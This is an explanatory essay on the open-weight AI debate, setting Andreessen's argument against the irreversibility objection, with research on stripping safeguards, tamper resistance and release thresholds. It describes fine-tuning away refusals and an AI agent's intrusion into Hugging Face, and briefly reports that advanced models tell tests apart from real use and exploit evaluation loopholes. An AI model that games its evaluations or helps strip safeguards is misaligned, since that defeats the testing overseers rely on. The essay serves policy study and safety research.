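# Andreessen's case for unrestricted open-source AI and the objection that a release cannot be undone

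## What did Andreessen argue, and why do critics say a release cannot be undone?

Open-source AI is AI that its developers publish for anyone to download, run and modify. Politicians and technologists have argued over whether to restrict it since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Few people have opposed restriction as flatly as Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he called for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He has money at stake, as his firm describes itself in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) as a leading investor in open-source AI developers.

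Critics answer that a developer who publishes a model can never take it back. This hardly matters for most models, but it might matter a great deal for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. The critics want developers to hold such models back or widen access to them in stages.

The dispute resurfaced in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them. Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter, but Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with open ones, did not.

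### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send requests to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. Strictly, "open source" requires more, such as the training code, but most people use the two terms interchangeably in policy arguments. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, all of them Chinese. Some open models need specialised hardware, and others run on a personal device.

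Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for people who want help with malware and close their accounts. It can add a new filter when somebody gets around the old one, and it can shut the model down if it proves more dangerous than expected. A government can also order the developer to cut off access. In June 2026 the US government prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, took this as a possible sign of more regulation. Nobody could enforce such an order on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

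A developer that publishes weights gives up all these controls. The released model still has any caution the developer trained into it, such as refusing harmful requests. But people who have the weights can often remove that caution by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples.

Both sides accept that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, but they disagree about what follows. The July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), by two policy writers at Andreessen's firm, relies on the same loss of control to argue that a law requiring developers to revoke licences amounts to a ban, because nobody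 can revoke an open-source licence.

### The argument of "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen's essay is mostly about fears of AI in general, with one paragraph on open source near the end. He dismisses four of the five risks he discusses: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, saying there is "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile states to do harm.

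Some people would therefore ban AI before it does harm, which Andreessen thinks is impossible. Unlike plutonium, AI is "math and code", which he calls the easiest material in the world to get. Anyone can learn to build it from free courses, books and papers, and by mid-2023 good open-source versions were multiplying daily. He says that stopping this would take a world government that monitored every computer and sent agents to seize graphics processors, and that oppression on that scale would leave no society to protect.

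He proposes two other remedies. The first is existing law. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. If a new one turns up, he says, "we ban that use". The second is to use AI for defence, because he argues that the capabilities that make it dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful to the people whose job is to prevent harm. He wants governments and companies to use AI for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists. To counter fake video, for example, he would have people sign genuine content cryptographically and keep the faking tools legal.

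Andreessen's case for open source in particular relies on a story economists tell about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned for the ban on alcohol and bootleggers got rich from it. In AI, he says, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out startups and open-source rivals. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis. He argues that free open-source models would keep a cartel from forming and give students everywhere something to learn on. He also thinks the greatest risk is that China comes to dominate AI, which he sees as a reason to develop AI faster.

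Andreessen's recommendation goes further than his premises support. In the passage about tyranny, he argues against trying to stop AI altogether. Many milder rules lie between a worldwide ban and no barriers at all, such as requiring a company to test its most powerful model before it posts the weights. Few companies can afford to train such models, and a government could inspect those few without watching every computer on earth. Andreessen's only arguments against such a rule are his predictions that large companies will capture the regulator and that restrictions, once begun, will keep growing. (He writes of social media that the slippery slope is "an inevitability".) Both predictions may be right, but he supports them only with one banking law and his own experience of fights over content moderation, which is weak evidence for a rule with no exceptions.

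Andreessen has not retreated from this position since. In January 2026 his firm re-released a talk in which he defends the essay, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) notes that by June he had a seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In an August 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025), he complained that open-weight models are not open enough, because developers keep the training data to themselves, which makes the models hard to audit.

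The firm's wording is milder than Andreessen's. Ramaswamy and Perault want lawmakers to "ban the bans" and to free open-source developers from liability for what others do with their models, but they accept that whoever first trains a model may have some disclosure duties. The signatories of the letter Microsoft published oppose "premature restrictions", which leaves room for restrictions at the right time. They also favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Critics object to that standard because a harm demonstrated after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

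### The objection

The people who answered Andreessen by name mostly argued about issues other than whether a release can be undone. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* disputes his claim that AI has no goals because it is not alive. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay almost page by page, comes a little closer to the objection but does not discuss the release of weights. He writes beside the passage on bad people that technologies are not neutral and that "we need case-by-case thinking here". Beside the passage on defence, he asks who will build all these defences, given how little Andreessen wants government to do.

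The investor Vinod Khosla did argue with Andreessen about openness, on X in March 2024. Khosla's firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019 (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He was thinking of China, and believed the United States was in a technological and economic war with it.

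If AI were like the atomic bomb, Andreessen argued, the laboratories would need armed guards and constant surveillance of their own staff, but what they had was "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed that China was already downloading their research every night. By this reasoning, the government would have to nationalise OpenAI at once, though Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, makes clear that Andreessen did not want this. Andreessen then called the whole argument absurd, because AI "isn't nukes, it's math".

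Andreessen's point about theft is a fair answer to Khosla, because if Chinese spies have the weights anyway, a closed laboratory keeps little from China. The same point is a much weaker answer to worries about lone criminals or small terrorist groups, who do not have spies inside OpenAI and would get the weights only if someone published them.

That worry belongs to the objection proper, which its holders aim at the position and not at Andreessen in particular. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared open-sourcing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, as Ramaswamy and Perault recall. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 27 July 2026 that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He was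 replying to the industry letter and did not mention Andreessen. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, see what people do with them or shut anyone out.
2. People who hold the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
3. Some models are, or will be, so capable that a few malicious users could do enormous harm with them before police or defenders could stop it.
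4. A developer often cannot tell before release whether its model is one of these, but testing and monitored use would help it find out.
5. A developer that waits can still publish later, while one that publishes cannot go back to waiting.

Therefore, developers should withhold the weights of any model above some level of dangerous capability, or widen access to it in stages, until they have good evidence that release is safe enough.

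The fact that a release cannot be undone is little reason by itself to withhold a model. Nobody can recall a published chemistry textbook either, and hardly anyone wants to stop publishing those. The objection also depends on the claims that some models are dangerous enough to withhold and that waiting would reveal which ones. Someone who rejects either claim can agree that a release is irreversible and still favor publishing. The objection also does not apply to most open models. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on the category. He asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

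The objection is strongest against Andreessen's reliance on existing law. A legislature can ban a bad use of AI, but the tool stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it. This may be tolerable for fraud, because fraudsters reoffend and the police can eventually catch them. But if someone used AI to start a pandemic, the first offence would do the damage, and prosecuting them afterwards could not reverse the deaths.

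His claim that AI is already everywhere also doesn't justify publishing stronger models, even though those already public in June 2023 could not be recalled. The general methods may be like air, as he puts it, but a particular set of weights is a file that can be kept secret, as a password can, and it stays on the developer's servers until someone posts or steals it. He is still right that other developers will catch up. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. At that pace, a developer that holds back alone would delay the public release of similar capabilities by months.

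Whether gaining months is worthwhile depends on the defenders, and Andreessen relies on them too. He assumes wide access will help them enough to make the world safer. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. For example, a capable enough model might let someone quickly weaponise a virus from widely available materials, while a defence takes years even when everything goes well. He offers this as a worry for testers to check, and Anthropic has no more proof of it than Andreessen has of the opposite.

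### An illustration of the value of waiting

A small calculation shows how much work irreversibility does in the argument. The numbers are invented, and the example is only an illustration.

Suppose the open release of a safe model is worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case release does total harm L and no good. The developer can publish now, or it can give monitored access for one period, learn for certain whether the model is safe, and publish only if it is. Waiting loses only the first period's benefit.

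| Choice | Model is safe (95%) | Model is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, no recall possible | 20 | −L | 19 − 0.05L |
| Publish now, recall possible after one period | 20 | −L/2 | 19 − 0.025L |
| Wait one period | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |

If the developer can't recall the weights, waiting is better when 9.5 is more than 19 − 0.05L. L must therefore exceed 190, which is nine and a half times the total benefit of a safe release. If the developer could recall the weights after the first period, and the harm fell evenly over the two periods, a premature release would do only half the damage and L would have to exceed 380. So irreversibility halves the amount of harm that justifies a delay. If most of the harm came late, because attackers need time to learn what a model can do, recall would prevent more of it. With only a tenth of the harm in the first period, L would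 have to exceed 1,900 to justify waiting when recall is possible.

The example generously assumes that waiting reveals without error whether a model is dangerous. If the tests missed half of all dangerous models, and a late release still did the full harm, L would have to exceed 380 for waiting to win, even if a release could not be recalled. But the example also treats monitored access as worthless to the public, which is too harsh. If monitored access to a safe model brought 6 of the 10, the threshold would fall from 190 to 76. The 5% matters more than either assumption. At 1%, L would have to exceed 990.

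The example also leaves out other developers. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in the first period whatever this developer does, the public gets both the benefit and the harm, and waiting achieves nothing. If the rival only might publish, the break-even figure stays at 190, because that possibility reduces the expected gain and the expected loss from waiting in the same proportion.

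## How well do safeguards survive release, and where would critics draw the line?

Critics who raise this objection assume that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which researchers have tested repeatedly since 2023. Training a model to refuse harmful requests has never stopped a determined person for long, but keeping it from learning dangerous information works better.

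### Removing a model's refusals

Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in 2023, and Meta had invested heavily in training it to refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 and the altered one refused 5. The altered model also refused only 5 of the 520 requests in an older set. Its general ability held up, with a score of 63% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 62% for the original.

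A low refusal rate shows that a model will try to help with anything, but not that it could help someone cause a catastrophe. The answers that Lermen and colleagues printed included advice on manipulating a partner and a fake newspaper article about the benefits of smoking. These are harmful, but far less serious than helping to cause a pandemic. On the older set, the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request", so a useless answer would have counted as compliance. They wrote that the potential for misusing the models of the time was limited, but that they were worried about later ones.

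Only one person has to do this work for each model, because anyone can download the result. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. The largest models are harder to alter. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which for now limits the risk mostly to well-resourced groups, but that such a group could publish its altered version for everyone else. They come from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3 and so has a stake in open release.

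### Defences against tampering

A model is tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive attempts by someone holding the weights to remove them. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that a recent preprint had found no current approach that withstands all tampering attacks. The description fits *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences built in. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied. To exclude attacks that wrecked the model, they counted only those that preserved at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test.

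Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack. With its settings tuned, Booster cut one model's score after a weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, so such methods may at least stop careless users or attackers who make very little effort.

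Most of these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), but the defences did no better in a few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion. A more important limit is that *TamperBench* covers only defences that make a model refuse. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes much longer than removing its refusals.

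Filtering training data has the best record so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to protein models. Models trained without viral proteins became worse at modelling them but no worse at modelling other proteins, and the larger the model, the harder it was to restore the missing ability. This trend is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than those in the study, which had at most 3 billion parameters.

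Adding other methods to filtering may protect a model better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also pushed the model away from unwanted knowledge at intervals during its main training, using ordinary medical text as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed for a model protected only by filtering.

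These results are not yet strong enough to rely on for a powerful model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes a niche topic or tries to prevent a general tendency such as toxicity. A version OpenAI tried on its open model gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues note that a user can give a filtered model the missing documents and ask it to work from them. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses formal proofs to argue against treating missing information as a guarantee.

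Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data an attacker needs. Developers should therefore judge an open model by what it can do without its safeguards, and after a skilled attacker has tried to make it more dangerous. Lermen and colleagues recommended this kind of test in 2023, and OpenAI ran one in 2025.

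### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and released it in August. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before the release, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked on them. They trained it on these tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into systems set up for the purpose.

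They then compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High" capability in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for assessing dangerous abilities. They also compared it with other developers' open-weight models and found that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

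The comparison with o3 is the more informative of the two. If o3 is not capable enough to be a serious danger, neither is a weaker model, however hostile its owner. But OpenAI set the "High" threshold itself, and it may be too lenient for open models. Tse and colleagues argue that an ability a developer can tolerate when it can monitor users and ban accounts may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can alter. The result also depends on how well OpenAI simulated attackers. A hostile laboratory with better data, or an amateur with the tools of 2027, might draw more capability from the same weights.

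Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise the comparison with other models as a "moving target" and object that OpenAI decided under its own framework, without outside oversight. They note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared. This doesn't count against the study, because OpenAI assumed from the start that people would make them.

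### Where to draw the line

The idea of withholding only the most capable models is about as old as Andreessen's essay. In 2023, its early proponents accepted that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. But they argued that some highly capable models expected soon might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not open-source those models, at least at first. It is hard to judge whether a particular model's risks are that extreme, and later proposals try to specify what should be measured and who should measure it.

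*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in finding such a path. The company asks whether a model is safe, including after someone removes its guardrails, and whether the world is ready for it, for example because organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. The company proposes that the developer decide how to release the model, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports, perhaps starting with monitored access or with vetted defenders. A model held back today could become safe to publish once defences improve.

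The company applied this to its own model Inkling before release. It ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the model to bring out its most harmful abilities. It concluded, mainly by comparing Inkling with existing open models, that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. It has not yet shown how it would decide about a model more capable than existing open ones, when the outside world's readiness would matter much more.

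The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, would leave less of the judgement to developers. *Beyond the binary* (2025) proposes that government AI safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would still publish most models openly. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, they might let only credentialed researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive records. Other researchers could use the model in a closed environment without getting the weights. CFG accepts that some models may never be safe enough for any open tier. Limiting downloads to credentialed researchers also depends on every one of them keeping the weights secure, since one leak would amount to a full release.

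Amodei opposes a ban. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he called for mandatory testing of both open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risks of a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks the tests should settle whether open models pose more risk. But he does not say what result would stop a release or who would judge it, so a developer could fail every test and still publish the model.

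Tse and colleagues are more definite about what follows from a result. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even from maliciously altered versions.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

They want lower limits for open models than for closed ones. They weigh a model's abilities against who could use it, where, and how well society could cope with the harm, so the same model might be too dangerous this year and acceptable in three years. They call for a "holistic judgment" and leave it to the developer, so two companies could reach opposite answers about the same model and both say they had followed the framework.

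### What the law requires

The European Union has some binding rules for open-weight developers. As Tse and colleagues summarise the AI Act and its Code of Practice, providers of openly licensed general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test them against attack, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model enough to change its capabilities or risks significantly becomes its provider. That puts duties on a company that retrains and sells a model, but an anonymous user who strips out the refusals seems unlikely to file incident reports. None of these duties is a general ban on publishing weights above some level of capability.

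China's national cybersecurity standards committee has called on model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. This guidance covers how people use a published model and does not address whether to publish it. In the United States, Amodei was still asking for mandatory testing in July 2026, though he was heartened that the Trump administration had moved in that direction. Export controls are another possible tool, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, these controls work only "at the right chokepoints".

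### How a threshold can fail

A threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to apply it. Tse and colleagues warn that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers have also overestimated their own defences. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers on tamper resistance often claim that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred. If an open model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested, the only remedy Tse and colleagues can suggest is for the rest of society to respond.

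Poor tests also weaken the case for waiting. In the invented example earlier, missing half of all dangerous models doubled the harm needed to justify a delay. Staged access partly remedies this, because thousands of monitored users may discover an ability that a few evaluators missed while the developer can still respond.

Comparing each model with those already published, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did, can fail in a subtler way. Tse and colleagues observe that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by more than 60%. A fixed limit on capability would catch this, but it would also stop a developer from publishing a model no more dangerous than one already public.

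The hardest problem is that a threshold binds only the developers who adopt it. In CFG's example from 2025, Anthropic said that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been the safer model, but there was no common test to compare the two models' risks.

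An American law would not settle this either. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot are mostly beyond the reach of US law, as a Tech Policy Press article pointed out in July 2026. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because it is in China's interest too.

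A company can also adopt a threshold without a treaty. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights in August 2026, and it co-wrote the three-zone framework that November. It has not yet faced the harder case of a finished model that falls in the red zone.

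## What do defenders of open weights reply?

Defenders of open weights seldom deny that a release is permanent, but they dispute how much harm it adds and point to what the public would lose without it. Most of their replies work well against a general ban but less well against a threshold that would restrict only the most dangerous models.

### Counting only the added harm

A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if an encyclopaedia explains it too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this thought into a method. (The 25 researchers included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which both had a stake in open models.) They define marginal risk as the harm from deliberate misuse that open models add to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. An analyst who wants to show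 such a risk should:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how much of this harm happens without open models;
3. establish what defences already exist;
4. show what open models add, given those defences;
5. judge how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right, but none was enough to show that open models increase the danger.

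They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find security flaws automatically, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models this way, attackers had already used such tools for years, and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, the model may run on a phone, and no developer can block the request. The low rating depended on stated assumptions, above all that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not give attackers a dramatic advantage.

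The US government took up the idea in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had asked for public comments on open weights and received 332. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, track how long open models take to match closed ones, develop thresholds and be ready to act.

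Ramaswamy and Perault summarise NTIA's advice to the government as to monitor open models but "not take steps to restrict their availability". That is fair for 2024, but it leaves out that NTIA listed restrictions on access among the steps the government should prepare for. NTIA also cautioned that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because other unsafe systems exist.

Little of the evidence has appeared since. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools, and Casper and colleagues still call the added risk of open models unclear. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four testing standards the paper proposes, and most met none. According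 to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the Trump administration's voluntary safety review for AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Defenders can still say that nobody has shown a large marginal risk, but that is partly because few people have looked for one.

Critics accept measuring marginal risk but worry about the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that developers often conflate, the world before modern AI and the most dangerous models already available. Comparing a new model with the second, as OpenAI did in part for gpt-oss, lets small increases in risk build up unnoticed.

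The permanence of releases makes this worse. If developers could withdraw their models, the baseline could fall again, but each release raises it permanently and makes the next one look more harmless. To address this, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, calls for companies or regulators to decide how much total risk is tolerable before they measure what one model adds.

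### If others will publish anyway

Andreessen regards AI as mathematics that nobody can contain. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen's firm, a16z, calls regulating such mathematics in the United States "a fool's errand" in the firm's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), because people elsewhere will develop it. If they are right, a developer that withholds a model gives up the benefits and prevents almost none of the harm.

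The invented example from earlier shows what must be true for this argument to work. In that example, waiting became the better choice once the total harm L exceeded 190, and the mere possibility of a rival release did not change that threshold. The table adds cases in which others supply a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, or the reverse.

| What others supply anyway | Added value of publishing now | Added value of waiting | Waiting is better if L exceeds |
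|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 − 0.05L | 9.5 | 190 |
| A perfect substitute, with 90% probability | 1.9 − 0.005L | 0.95 | 190 |
| Nine tenths of the harm, none of the benefit | 19 − 0.005L | 9.5 | 1,900 |
| Nine tenths of the benefit, none of the harm | 1.9 − 0.05L | 0.95 | 19 |

The reply therefore succeeds only if others supply a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. This might be true where criminals already have all the AI they need, while schools and small firms would gain something new. But closed models may already give most people most of what they want, under monitoring. An open release would then add little except access for people whom the closed developers would have cut off, and L would have to exceed only 19.

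A likely substitute does reduce the benefit of waiting. If L is 1,000, waiting is better by 40.5 when nobody else would publish, and by about 4 when a rival probably will. A company that expected to lose 5 in business by waiting would therefore hold back if nobody else would publish, but publish if a rival probably would. If several companies reason like this, each publishes because it expects the others to, and their expectations prove correct. A rule that bound them all would change the probability that a rival publishes, which no single company can do.

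*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes a similar trap in company safety policies. Some developers allow themselves to weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI points out that a company can easily misjudge a rival's model, and that one company lowering its standards could lead many others to do so at the same time.

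The inevitability argument is also hard to reconcile with another concern at a16z. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, warns in the same episode that a Chinese company could keep its largest model to itself for six months to get a head start on everyone who depends on its releases. If he is right, a competitor will release an equivalent open model when it suits them, and the delay gives people defending against misuse some time to prepare.

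### Many eyes and better defenders

Programmers have long argued that open code is safer because more people check it. Ramaswamy and Perault quote a maxim they credit to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The signatories of the July 2026 letter that Microsoft published likewise expect a broad community of researchers to find weaknesses in open AI models and develop safeguards for them.

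A programmer can read a program's code, find the faulty line and send out a correction. Nobody can read billions of weights this way, so researchers have to infer a model's flaws largely from tests, and fixing one usually takes more training. More importantly, people who run Linux install a security fix because the flaw exposes their own machines, whereas someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a safer version. Public scrutiny may therefore reveal that a published model is dangerous without stopping criminals from using the copies they already have.

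Outside scrutiny is still valuable. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of safety research require the weights, and that closed developers regularly retire models that other scientists need in order to reproduce a result. Critics have benefited too, since Lermen and colleagues could show how cheaply safeguards can be removed because Meta had published Llama 2. Some of this work could happen before release, though, if developers gave vetted researchers early access.

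In July 2026 the defenders gained an example of closed models' safeguards obstructing a legitimate investigation. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models and one of the letter's signatories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

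The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the exposed credentials left the company's network.

Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models behind the attack were closed as well. OpenAI said they were a combination of its own models, including one it had not yet released. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reads the incident as evidence against "a walled garden approach".

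More narrowly, the episode is good evidence that crude safeguards can deny defenders a model's help when they most need it, and that keeping a model's weights private does not make the model harmless. But Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. A closed provider could also exempt verified security teams from its filters, although the teams would then have to send the log outside their network.

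Attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did, and one incident isn't enough to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for automated flaw-finding assumed that stronger models would not change the balance much. An AI agent that carries out a whole intrusion is a good reason to recheck that assumption.

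### Power and China

Other defenders focus on who will control AI. Ben Horowitz, who founded a16z with Andreessen, considers open source critical for security, innovation and competition. Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini discuss what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate the field (*Ben Horowitz*, 2026).

The July letter makes the case more fully. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft led it with Nvidia, which sells the chips that both open and closed models run on. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google, even though both sell closed models. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few suppliers. A customer that has the weights can adapt the model, keep its data in-house and avoid dependence on one provider.

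Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open weights let more people decide what a model may do. The developer of a closed model decides this alone for everyone who uses it, much as a social media company decides what people may post. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that openness does much to reduce market concentration in chips and computing, and they estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Most people can therefore only modify models that a large developer has chosen to release, and the developer can stop releasing new ones.

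How much this reply counts against a release threshold depends on which models the threshold blocks. Blocking only the rare model with unusual knowledge of pathogens would hardly reduce competition. But if the threshold blocks every leading model, the most powerful AI stays with a few companies and the governments that can give them orders, and the defenders' worry becomes serious.

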